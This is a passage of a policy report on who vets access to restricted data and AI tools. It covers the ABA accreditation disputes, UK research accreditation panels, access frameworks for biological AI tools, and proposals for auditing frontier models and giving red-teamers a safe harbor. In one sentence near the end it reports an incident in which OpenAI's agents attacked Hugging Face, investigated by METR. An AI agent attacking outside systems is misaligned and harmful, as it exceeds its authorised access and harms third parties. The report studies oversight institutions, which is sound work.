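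Moody (2026), in *Tennessee Looks Beyond ABA for Law School Accreditation*, also counts Ohio, whose supreme court had proposed a similar change by July. Republicans lead all five states.

The practical effect has been small so far. The Texas court promised to use "simple, objective, and ideologically neutral criteria", according to KERA News' *Texas becomes first state to end American Bar Association oversight* (2026). But its first list contained exactly the schools the ABA council had accredited, as Bloomberg Government's *Florida, Ohio Consider Dropping ABA After Texas Cuts Ties* (2026) noted. Texas wants other states to keep accepting its graduates, and many of those states still ask for ABA accreditation.

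Officials have given an economic reason and a political one. The economic reason is Stigler's argument, which the FTC supports with the dental case. The FTC told Ohio that practicing lawyers have an incentive to limit the number of competitors, and that the law professors and administrators who dominate the council have one to block cheaper kinds of legal education. Of the council's 21 members, 14 held or had held posts at universities or law schools. They have a conflict of interest even though their expertise is an obvious reason to choose them.

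The political objection concerned a standard that required law schools to show a commitment to diversity. An April 2025 executive order called the standard unlawful, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions. Wendel (2026), who writes about legal ethics, thinks in *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?* that this was the conservatives' primary objection and that competition had nothing to do with it. The sequence of events does suggest this. The economic criticism could still be correct, whatever the motives of those who now make it.

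The council suspended its diversity standard in early 2025 and repealed it in September 2026 by 10 votes to 6, hoping to keep its federal recognition, according to Law360's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard*. In November it also loosened its rules on full-time teachers, students without a bachelor's degree and hours in the classroom (Hill, 2026, *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements*). Its chair, Carla Pratt, said the council had made the changes in the interests of students, schools and the public. Some of them may well reduce the cost of a law degree, as the FTC wanted. But because the council changed its rules while an official was deciding its future, it can hardly prove that it acted freely.

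By then the threat to the council concerned its structure. In August the Education Department's staff recommended ending the council's recognition and accused it of more than two dozen violations. At a hearing in September, an advisory committee spent seven hours on the case but could not resolve whether the council was "separate and independent" from the wider association, as federal law requires. Blake (2026), in *Accreditor Panel Tables Vote on ABA Recognition*, reports the evidence against its independence: the association sends out the council's bills, approves its members and hosts its annual meeting, and the council must consult the association's House of Delegates on policy changes.

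Most of the committee agreed that the council was not independent enough. Jennifer Blum, a House Republican appointee, proposed giving the council 12 months to fix the problem, since ending recognition would not make it independent. Other members wanted to end recognition immediately, and the committee made no recommendation. The council maintains that it is separate from the association, and Daniel Thies, its chair when Alabama made its decision, defended national accreditation as the best guarantee of competent and ethical lawyers (ABA Journal's *Alabama cuts ABA Legal Ed council from bar licensure process*).

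Nicholas Kent, the department's senior official for higher education, has until December 23, 2026, to decide whether to end the council's recognition. Veterans can use their federal education benefits only at law schools with a federally recognized accreditor. If Kent ends the council's recognition, no law school will qualify, according to experts cited in *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026).

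### Law, fees and numbers

The same administration distrusted the American Bar Association both as a judge of nominees and as an accreditor of law schools. It could end the first role with a letter, but federal recognition of the association's accrediting council is governed by law, so officials had to publish their accusations, hear the council's defense in public and consult a committee, which was divided. Laws on veterans' benefits and bar admission also made it disruptive to remove the council without a replacement. These protections delayed any loss of recognition but may not prevent it.

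Members' money and numbers gave bar associations only limited protection. Fees can free a bar from donors and from annual government grants, and the committee that rated judges depended mostly on volunteers. But the committee also needed information that the Justice Department controlled, so the government could hinder its work without cutting its budget. In Istanbul, the original bar's size helped it survive the competition that parliament had authorized. A court still ordered its leaders removed, even though the bar had 65,000 members and its general assembly had voted in the leaders' favor.

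Of the protections, voluntary separation failed most clearly. The judicial committee kept its files from the association's leaders, yet Bondi still held the association's politics against it. The association partly controlled the accreditation council's billing and appointments, and the council's opponents made that their main complaint. English law at least assigns someone outside the profession to check the separation.

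A bar that vetted lawyers for access to an AI model would need that kind of outside check to stop it from favoring its own members. If the developer had no duty to supply the model to the lawyers the bar approved, it could stop cooperating when it disliked the bar's choices, as the Justice Department did.

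## Accreditation panels and institutions that vouch: official statistics and biological AI tools

British government departments can also withhold data after an official panel has approved its use, yet researchers use the departments' confidential data on a large scale. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share records for research in the public interest, once a specialist has removed the details that identify people and businesses. By July 2026 more than 6,400 researchers, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 secure facilities had accreditation under the Act, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on revising the criteria.

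Two proposals from early 2026 would bring similar vetting to AI tools for biology. Under one, universities and other research employers would vouch for their own scientists. Unlike the British system, which has operated for years, the biological proposals have had very little use in practice.

### Person, project and facility

The UK Statistics Authority, a public body that oversees official statistics, approves three things separately. Its *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* explains what each has to show:

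- The researcher needs suitable qualifications or experience and may have to pass a course on using data safely.
- The project must be lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest, and must ask only for appropriate data.
- The facility needs secure systems and skilled staff, who check every result before the researcher can take it away.

An accredited researcher still needs approval for each new project. Separating the two approvals would suit AI access, because a gatekeeper that had already approved a newsroom's testers and their workplace would only have to judge each proposed test.

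The UK Statistics Authority publishes registers of researchers, projects and facilities. These help outsiders see who has access, but a project register could also warn the subject of an investigation. Unlawfully disclosing personal information can be a crime, and the Authority can withdraw accreditation. Its draft criteria, on which it consulted until October 23, 2026, list dishonest applications and breaches of data law among the grounds for withdrawal. They also list bringing the scheme "into disrepute", which is vague enough that an official could use it against a critic, though there is no sign that anyone has.

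The Research Accreditation Panel oversees the approvals under terms of reference set out in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). The National Statistician, the country's most senior official statistician, appoints the panel's independent chair, currently Paul Boyle, the vice-chancellor of Swansea University. The chair and the Authority's legal and data team oversee the appointment of other members. The panel must have at least six independent members and at least three from the government bodies that supply data, with no upper limit on the number of officials.

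The advertisement for the first members, when the Authority recruited them, described a panel with a "majority of independent members" (Royal Statistical Society's *UKSA seeks Research Accreditation Panel members* (2018)). The current panel has seven independent members, including the chair, and 11 people listed under government departments and devolved administrations. Two of the seven used to be senior government statisticians. Including officials is reasonable because they know the data best, but a researcher who wants to show that a welfare policy failed may face a panel that includes an official from the welfare department.

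Officials' votes matter most in difficult cases. Staff at the secure facilities check routine applications against a standard the panel has approved, and the Authority then accredits those that meet it. The panel reviews these decisions only periodically. It considers harder applications by email. Every member assigned to an application must approve it, so a single official among them can block it. Members must declare conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, withdraw.

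The terms of reference provide for publishing summaries of rejected applications, with reasons, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does. The appeals process is weaker because applicants can challenge a decision only for a breach of procedure or another material irregularity, not for misjudging the project, and the panel's chair helps decide the appeal.

### The department's refusal

Approval does not entitle anyone to the data. Each department decides whether to release its own records, even for an accredited project.

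In May 2025 officials from the business department and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked the panel to approve a study of business growth using payroll data from HMRC, the tax authority, which had not yet agreed. The UK Statistics Authority's head of legal and data services told members that the rules did not require HMRC's agreement first. The panel still would approve only an exploratory project using ONS data until HMRC consented, according to the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025). Researchers cannot publish results from exploratory projects.

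Members worried that applicants might use the panel's approval to press departments to release data. The terms of reference now say that the department should agree before the panel considers a project, except in rare cases. HMRC has a duty to protect taxpayers, and the applicants in this case were officials, so the episode is not evidence that HMRC was silencing a critic. But some pressure would help an outside researcher, because a department would have to explain why it refused a project the panel had already found sound. Since the department normally decides first, a researcher it turns down may never reach the panel, and the refusal would not appear in the panel's published rejections.

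Departments have other reasons to hesitate. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Processes*, a review by the Authority's regulatory arm, reports that they may fear negative findings will damage their reputations. They also worry that analysts who misunderstand the data will publish mistakes. The law requires researchers to publish, which benefits the public but gives a nervous department a reason to refuse access at the start.

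A facility can also stop supplying data. In September 2025 the panel learned that the Integrated Data Service, which ONS runs, would no longer accept unsolicited applications from outside researchers, so that it could concentrate on ONS's own statistics. Existing projects could continue, and the panel renewed the service's accreditation, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025). The panel could certify that the service was secure, but it did not make the service accept applicants. The draft criteria would let the Authority withdraw accreditation from a facility that unreasonably refuses to provide its service, but this would penalise the facility without giving researchers the data.

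### How long it takes, and who can use it

Panel members have five working days to respond to an application, but their review is only one stage, and there appears to be no official figure for how long the whole process takes. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) found that many users of secure facilities believed getting access took more than 12 months. These users often did not understand the stages or how long each should take, so their estimates are weak evidence of the actual wait. The Office for Statistics Regulation also heard from researchers at one facility whose waits had grown significantly without a clear explanation. It urged facilities and accreditors to consider publishing how long each stage takes.

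The delay directly affects scrutiny of the government. The Royal Statistical Society's *Case Study E* describes a policy researcher who has to reapply even for updated versions of datasets used before, and who may wait months to test a government proposal, by which time ministers may have adopted it.

Most health data fall outside the Act, and getting them can take even longer. *The road to hell winds on* describes a study of linked national health records that needed 39 documents and 2.5 years to get its data. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), officials plan for the panel to advise on accrediting secure facilities led by the health service, but the health secretary would grant the accreditation. The health secretary would therefore decide where researchers could examine the work of the secretary's own department.

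In some respects the British rules suit journalists and small groups better than Article 40 does. The draft criteria require a researcher to have a relevant degree or two years of applied research experience, but not an employer. Someone still gaining experience can work under an accredited researcher who takes responsibility. People who need to review the data before publication can also apply for accreditation, so an editor with the right background could check a reporter's evidence. But everyone must work from within the UK, and the department under investigation would know about the project because it has to agree to it.

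### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

Developers of biological AI tools usually decide who gets access, as Anthropic does when it vets scientists under its Life Sciences Verification Program. These tools learn from biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and viruses. A tool that predicts how easily a virus spreads could help scientists prepare a vaccine, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous variant.

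The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological security, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework sorts tools into four risk levels. It sets looser conditions for people who use a tool on the host's computers than for people who download it, because the host can still monitor use.

| Risk level and example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's computers |
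|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high: trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

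A tool may belong in a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. The framework's list of possible misuses comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, two research organizations. Developers would ideally assess the risk with biosecurity experts, but many cannot get such help. A developer working alone would have some reason to choose a low rating, since managing access costs money.

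The checks on users become stricter in steps:

1. To show that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
2. To confirm a reason for access, it also calls the user or checks a government ID, and looks for a link to science such as publications or conference talks. A reasonable explanation can take their place.
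3. To confirm a specific project, it also examines the plans. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional support, or contact a colleague who knows the work.

A reporter might pass the second step by explaining the investigation to the host, but the third would be much harder without an institution to confirm the project.

Much of this resembles existing practice. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address. Companies that make DNA to order check their customers, and for dangerous sequences they often check more than NTI proposes. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users.

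Nobody has reported testing the framework as a whole. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organizations that restricted biological resources or were considering it. One small foundation gave dataset access to people who asked by email, and saw no need for formal vetting because it already knew most of them. A US national laboratory planned to share some of its design systems with vetted collaborators, and let outsiders use its most integrated systems only on site and under supervision. Another laboratory group ran an epidemic model itself and briefed federal agencies on the results. Other organizations were still planning their access tiers. These cases show that restricted access can work among partners who know each other, but not how often the proposed checks would admit an impostor or reject an honest stranger.

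Universities may also have little reason to adopt the plan. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their software openly. It took years to persuade those committees to value open-source tools, and most would not yet count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. Maintaining a hosted service also costs money long after a tool's paper is published. NTI wants funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would reduce that cost but wouldn't change how committees decide promotions.

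### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026) proposes that scientists' employers help control access to biological AI tools. The name comes from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify whom they serve. The paper argues that checking the user is easier than judging every output, because software can recognize a protein that resembles a known toxin but cannot reliably tell whether a new design is harmful.

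The proposal has three layers. In the first, a scientist applies through a research institution, which confirms the applicant's identity, role and purpose. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for more dangerous tools, and refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and organizations. In the second, software screens the tool's outputs. If someone generates something like a viral protein, a reviewer can let the work continue if the user had said they were developing a flu vaccine, but the output would lead to a closer review if they had claimed to study mitochondria. In the third, the host watches for suspicious patterns over time, and a person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

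Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could start immediately, without new laws. The parts already exist. Software for comparing genetic sequences is in common use, though it misses new threats. Under the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories register with the government and control daily access, while the Justice Department screens individuals. But that program controls physical samples, which are harder to copy than a login. Feldman and colleagues report no trial of their three layers together, and they acknowledge that hosts would have to find the right alarm thresholds by experience. They also accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution, that a genuine employee could misuse a tool slowly, and that no access control works once a model is open for download.

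### The strengths and costs of vouching

Vouching spreads the work of vetting among people who know the applicant. A university can easily find out whether someone runs the laboratory named on a form, while an AI company would have to work this out from documents. Institutions also have reason to vouch carefully, because under Know Your Scientist a host could cut off an entire university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the host's tools.

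That penalty would make institutions cautious about sponsoring outsiders, although the proposal allows this for visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers. A university whose biologists depend on a tool would gain little by sponsoring a freelance journalist, and would risk its standing if anything went wrong. It might also hesitate to vouch for a professor who wanted to test the safety claims of a company that funds its laboratories. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which it sometimes would be, though a university may also refuse because its staff are busy or because the applicant has criticized it.

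Hosts would share lists of users and institutions they had excluded, so that a banned user could not simply move to another tool. A mistaken ban would spread the same way, and the proposal leaves appeals to each host.

Small NGOs and researchers in poorer countries would have particular trouble qualifying. Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks often favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially those in the Global South. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host might look for a biosafety committee or federally funded research, but a good laboratory in Kenya may never have held a US federal grant. Article 40's affiliation rule has a similar effect on newsrooms, though an EU regulator at least has to apply published conditions.

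Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people who have no institutional affiliation and don't work in cutting-edge biology to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. Their argument is persuasive for downloading such a model, but less so for supervised testing. The British draft criteria can omit an employer requirement partly because the data stay inside a secure facility whose staff check the results. An AI host could likewise let a freelancer run agreed tests in a controlled environment, and worry less about their affiliation.

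### Reaching recipients through their employers

Vouching also gives governments a new way to influence who gets access. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US research agencies make grants conditional on universities vetting the people who use biological AI tools. This could spread good practice quickly, but a university that depends on federal grants would find it hard to vouch for a scientist whom the administration disliked, even if no official reviewed the application. One of NTI's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves to a platform, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others doubted that foreign users would trust a platform run by the US government. The interviewees gave no examples of these fears being realized.

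A government can also openly override scientific vetting. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds genetic and health data that researchers can use only with permission. Normally the applicant's institution co-signs the request, and an NIH committee checks that the planned use respects the limits on the data. On April 4, 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and in Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. After that, a cancer researcher at a university in Shanghai could not get access, even if the university vouched for them and the project had merit.

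NIH acted to protect Americans' data from hostile governments. A committee that reviews research plans would struggle to judge whether a foreign state could force a hospital to hand over its files, and Anthropic once cited the same risk as a reason to refuse access. The NIH rule was also public and easy to apply, unlike the White House list of trusted partners. But it treated every institution in six countries alike, whatever its security or its record with the data. The British system also restricts location, but its rule applies to everyone, so a researcher from a British university cannot open the data from Paris or Beijing.

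## Proposals for independent vetting of access to frontier AI

Several proposals published since 2024 would bring outside bodies into decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these bodies would test models or check on developers. Few proposals specify who should decide which people may use a restricted model. British panels and NIH committees already make this kind of decision for confidential data.

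### Testing a model and vetting its users

Vetting recipients takes different expertise and access from evaluating models. A body that evaluates models checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer keeps its safety promises, so it needs engineers and deep access to the developer's systems. A body that vets recipients checks, for example, whether a newsroom is genuine and can protect a login. Its staff have to know the applicants but may never need access to the model. Evaluators are also recipients, because someone has to grant them access, and an evaluator that chose the other recipients could keep out anyone who might check its work.

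Toh and Jain would give both jobs to national AI safety institutes, which governments usually appoint and fund. Their plan has three tiers: open models for learning, stronger systems whose users may have to register, and frontier systems for vetted organizations and purposes. A system's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record would determine its tier. An international standards body, similar to the one that publishes internet protocols, could set the criteria and the conditions of access for each tier.

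Most of that work is classifying systems. An institute that is good at measuring a model's autonomy has no special skill at deciding whether a particular newspaper counts as a vetted organization. The top tier would also record each user's identity and activity, so a newsroom would again have to worry about who reads the logs.

### Letting universities and nonprofits choose researchers

The earliest of these proposals would first reduce the need for vetting, and only then move any of it elsewhere. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors published in March 2024, proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue people for good-faith research that follows established rules on reporting flaws, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for it.

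The legal safe harbor would protect researchers based on how they behave, so nobody would have to approve them in advance. In a dispute, researchers would have to justify their conduct, and the company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta then were under their own policies. This would help newsrooms that test public models, such as the New York Times, whose research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking, OpenAI had argued in court. But a safe harbor does not give researchers access to a model with fewer safeguards, and a company cannot waive criminal law, under which producing certain images may be illegal even in a test.

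Protecting accounts is harder, because a company has to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that companies let universities, government bodies or civil-society organizations authorize researchers. Each organization would approve researchers in its own network and be responsible for any misuse, which the developer could trace to that organization's access keys.

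One proposal is to run a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which developers already donate credits to researchers. NAIRR would help choose the partner organizations, including academic institutions abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for researchers who want Meta's data.

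Participation would be voluntary, and companies would keep some control. Longpre and colleagues recognize that a company could undermine the plan by accepting only a few partners or leaving out the more critical ones. They propose involving NAIRR to address this, but NAIRR is a federal program. An administration that stopped cooperating with the American Bar Association over the association's political statements could also pressure NAIRR to drop a university it disliked.

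Under the proposal's fallback, a company that refuses to share the decision would publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and give reasons. Ideally, an independent body would also review suspensions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's security program offered such a review in late 2026.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI adopted part of the legal safe harbor by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research". The scope remained unclear, and given the word "academic", journalists could not be confident that it covered them.

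### RUSI's plan for evaluators

RUSI's task force began with developers' fear of theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May, drew on consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, governments and civil society. Many of them met in online workshops in late 2025.

Its central tool is a matrix that rates six kinds of access against seven security risks, including model theft, password theft and accounts left open by mistake. The ability to alter a model's internals gets the highest overall risk rating. Sending queries is among the safest kinds of access, but an attacker can still use the answers to train an imitation of the model. The ratings come mostly from expert judgment, and the report recommends checking them against data from real evaluations.

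The report recommends work in three areas, which it calls pillars:

- common terms for levels of access;
- shared practices for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access;
- regular revision of the framework, using information that companies share about security incidents.

Hurel and colleagues describe current decisions about access as "ad hoc". They list vetting among the measures that developers and evaluators should handle jointly, and they want an evaluator's security assessed before access begins, but they do not propose a body to choose recipients. Their framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators or police, and it would be voluntary for developers.

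Google supported the project and has an interest in the outcome because the framework would apply to its own models. One suggested contract term would require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. This is sensible for security but could be a problem for journalists who want to publish what they find. There is no sign that Google dictated such terms, which resemble normal practice in security research. The participants also included Harrington and Vermeulen, whose 2024 study had criticized developers' control over access.

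### What EU law can already demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if that information is not enough. It can request access to the model through a technical interface, or to its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

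Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers, to evaluate a model on its behalf. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

The duty to supply access is binding, but it covers only people working for the Commission. An academic whom the Commission appoints would examine the model to answer the Commission's questions. These articles give newspapers and national parliaments no right to request access for themselves.

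Evaluators outside this procedure rely on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories promise independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel and colleagues). The Code also uses the term "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the term can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't explain what any of these involves.

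They propose three levels to fill the gap:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | A partial view of the internals, such as word probabilities, with substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | A full view of the internals, with comprehensive information | A fundamental change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

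Charnock and colleagues believe that the levels match the Code's three standards, but the Code does not require developers to accept that reading. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in RUSI's report. The levels were designed only for evaluators, but a common scale would also be useful to a vetting body. A promise to give a newsroom AL2 access is specific enough for someone to notice if the developer breaks it, while almost any access could satisfy a promise of "appropriate" access.

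### Private auditors, and who would license them

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes that private auditors check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true. Of its four levels of assurance, the paper recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second-lowest for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technology for the top two levels does not yet exist.

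Its plan for keeping auditors honest is more detailed than anything in the access proposals. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

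An accreditation program would certify the auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. The nonprofit would be modeled on the US board that supervises the accountants of public companies. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards.

Several of the co-authors work at organizations that assess AI companies or might do so, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but certification could also protect their employers from new competitors. An audited company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, but the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

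American lawmakers have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organization (IVO), which is a private auditor that a government designates or licenses. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, three states passed laws on third-party auditors in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

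| Measure | What it does | Must developers hire an auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed in September | Tells a state agency to publish criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405, signed in September | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered ones from audits of compliance with state law | It regulates the auditors |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July | Requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers | Yes |
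| Virginia HB 797 | Asks a state commission to recommend a licensing law | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, not passed | Would have licensed IVOs assess the largest developers' plans for reducing catastrophic risk | Yes, above certain sizes |

California's criteria must address conflicts of interest. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The state agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It is to consult a longer list of groups, including civil-society organizations, "as appropriate".

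Earlier drafts would have given IVOs more influence. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature dropped both ideas. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

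Without the presumption, developers that were careless cannot use a carelessly issued certificate to protect themselves. But developers also lost their main reason to hire an IVO, much as British publishers never faced the financial pressure that Parliament had planned to put on them. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

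OpenAI supported both California bills, while the trade group Business Software Alliance objected that they would fragment standards (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The advocacy group Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom also campaigns for the federal bill.

The much stronger FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria for licensing IVOs, according to Policy Gradients, which supports the bill. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and states could no longer impose new auditing duties on developers (BillTrack50). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

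These measures all concern auditors and models, but they could indirectly help some recipients. California's definition of an AI auditor includes universities and nonprofits. A research group could therefore apply for designation and show it to a developer as proof of competence, though the developer could still refuse it access.

Even an auditor with access may need the developer's help to use it. The evaluation group METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The free credits do not prove that METR was lenient, but few newsrooms could pay that much themselves, and accepting free credits would make them dependent on the company they were investigating.

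### Whether a developer has the legitimacy to choose

Some critics of Project Glasswing argue that even a well-meaning developer has no right to choose who receives such a powerful tool. If Anthropic favored applicants that make democracies more resilient, it would have to decide which countries were democratic enough, whom to supply when two groups claimed to be the government, and when to cut off an ally that was becoming authoritarian.

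A more modest rule, such as serving credible defenders first, leads to similar disputes, and settling them is more a political choice than a technical one. An American company may think of the firms that protect American customers, while people in a smaller country may want their own government's cybersecurity agency to come first.

This argument is strong for choices between governments but weaker for routine decisions, such as whether a penetration tester's certificates are genuine. A public body would find the political questions just as difficult, though it would have a better claim to answer them.

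The critics suggest four conditions for a better system. The existing cases show how each could be met without helping a newsroom or a court:

- An outside body should write the criteria. Article 40 meets this condition, and so does the British system for government data. But British departments can still withhold the data.
- An independent and democratically accountable body should oversee the decisions, and appointment by a democratic body would be enough. These two qualities can conflict: Commerce Secretary Lutnick answered to an elected president and so was not independent of that president.
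- No developer should decide alone. Anthropic's joint review with the US government meets this condition, but it gives a newsroom that is investigating both of them two gatekeepers with a reason to refuse.
- A national AI security institute should be able to test the most advanced models and ask a regulator to delay public release until defenses improve. This would evaluate models rather than applicants. The longer the delay, the longer approved recipients would have the model to themselves, so fair selection would become more important.

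None of the four conditions would require a developer to grant access to a recipient the gatekeeper had approved, or give a rejected applicant a right to appeal.

### Who is still left out

The safe-harbor proposal would help accountability institutions the most. Universities and civil-society organizations could authorize researchers, and its legal protection could cover a reporter who tests a public model. RUSI's framework includes independent researchers if they evaluate models. Otherwise, courts, legislatures and newsrooms would mainly read other people's findings under these plans. California's legislature, for example, will receive annual reports from IVOs, which may remove trade secrets and security details from them.

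Even arguments for tiered release tend to overlook who should vet the recipients. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the government or licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) should vet every frontier model before release, and that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should get each model first. The memo examines closely who should judge the model, but not who should decide which defenders are trusted.

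As of early December 2026, no independent intermediary is known to choose who receives restricted frontier models. Article 40 covers access to platforms' data, not to models with fewer restrictions. In the United States, developers and the federal government still choose the recipients, under Executive Order 14409 and through their informal dealings. NTI's plan for biological AI tools leaves the choice mostly to whoever hosts the tool.

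### Leaks, delay, expertise and capture

Developers also fear accidental leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Their proposals for preventing leaks in general include software that lets evaluators run deep tests without receiving the model. A body that only vetted applicants would pose less danger because it would not need the model. But it would hold a list of who was investigating whom, and would have to guard that list as carefully as a developer guards its weights.

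Delay is a stronger objection. Sexton notes that developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Fathom replies that competing private verifiers could keep improving their methods, because the FRONTIER Act would not write a single testing method into law. Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms for evaluations and a dedicated contact at each company to save time. Vetting people could be faster still if a gatekeeper did not repeat it for every new model, much as British researchers keep their accreditation from one project to the next.

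Outside bodies may also lack expertise. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers this too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, makes a similar complaint in its title about the office that would run the federal system. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors fill gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia. A vetting body would need less technical knowledge, because it could take a model's risk rating from an evaluator and concentrate on the applicants, but it would then rely on that evaluator being independent of the developer.

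The hardest objection to answer is that a new body would be one more institution that companies and politicians could capture. Sexton warns that IVOs could become "rubber stamps for industry" because the companies they audit pay them. The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary the decision to suspend a model, and the secretary could act for political reasons. Brundage and colleagues want their auditor of auditors to guard against lenient auditing, but the government would approve that body's standards, so it would protect applicants less well from ministers than from developers.

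Competition between private bodies could also affect vetting differently from auditing. A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. If it could also choose who vets applicants for access, it might prefer a strict body that turned away critics. If applicants chose instead, impostors would look for the least thorough body.

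## Appointment, payment and number of gates: how the designs compare

Whom a gatekeeper admits can depend on who appoints it and who pays it. An applicant's chances also depend on how many gatekeepers have to approve. Existing programs and proposals differ on all three:

| Case | Who writes the criteria | Who decides | Who pays for the vetting | Who can overrule | Who must deliver | Reasons and appeals |
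|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | Anthropic | The government can block access; no outside reviewer | Nobody | No promise of reasons; applicants may reapply |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | The government can block access; no outside reviewer | Nobody | No details of failed identity checks; no appeal |
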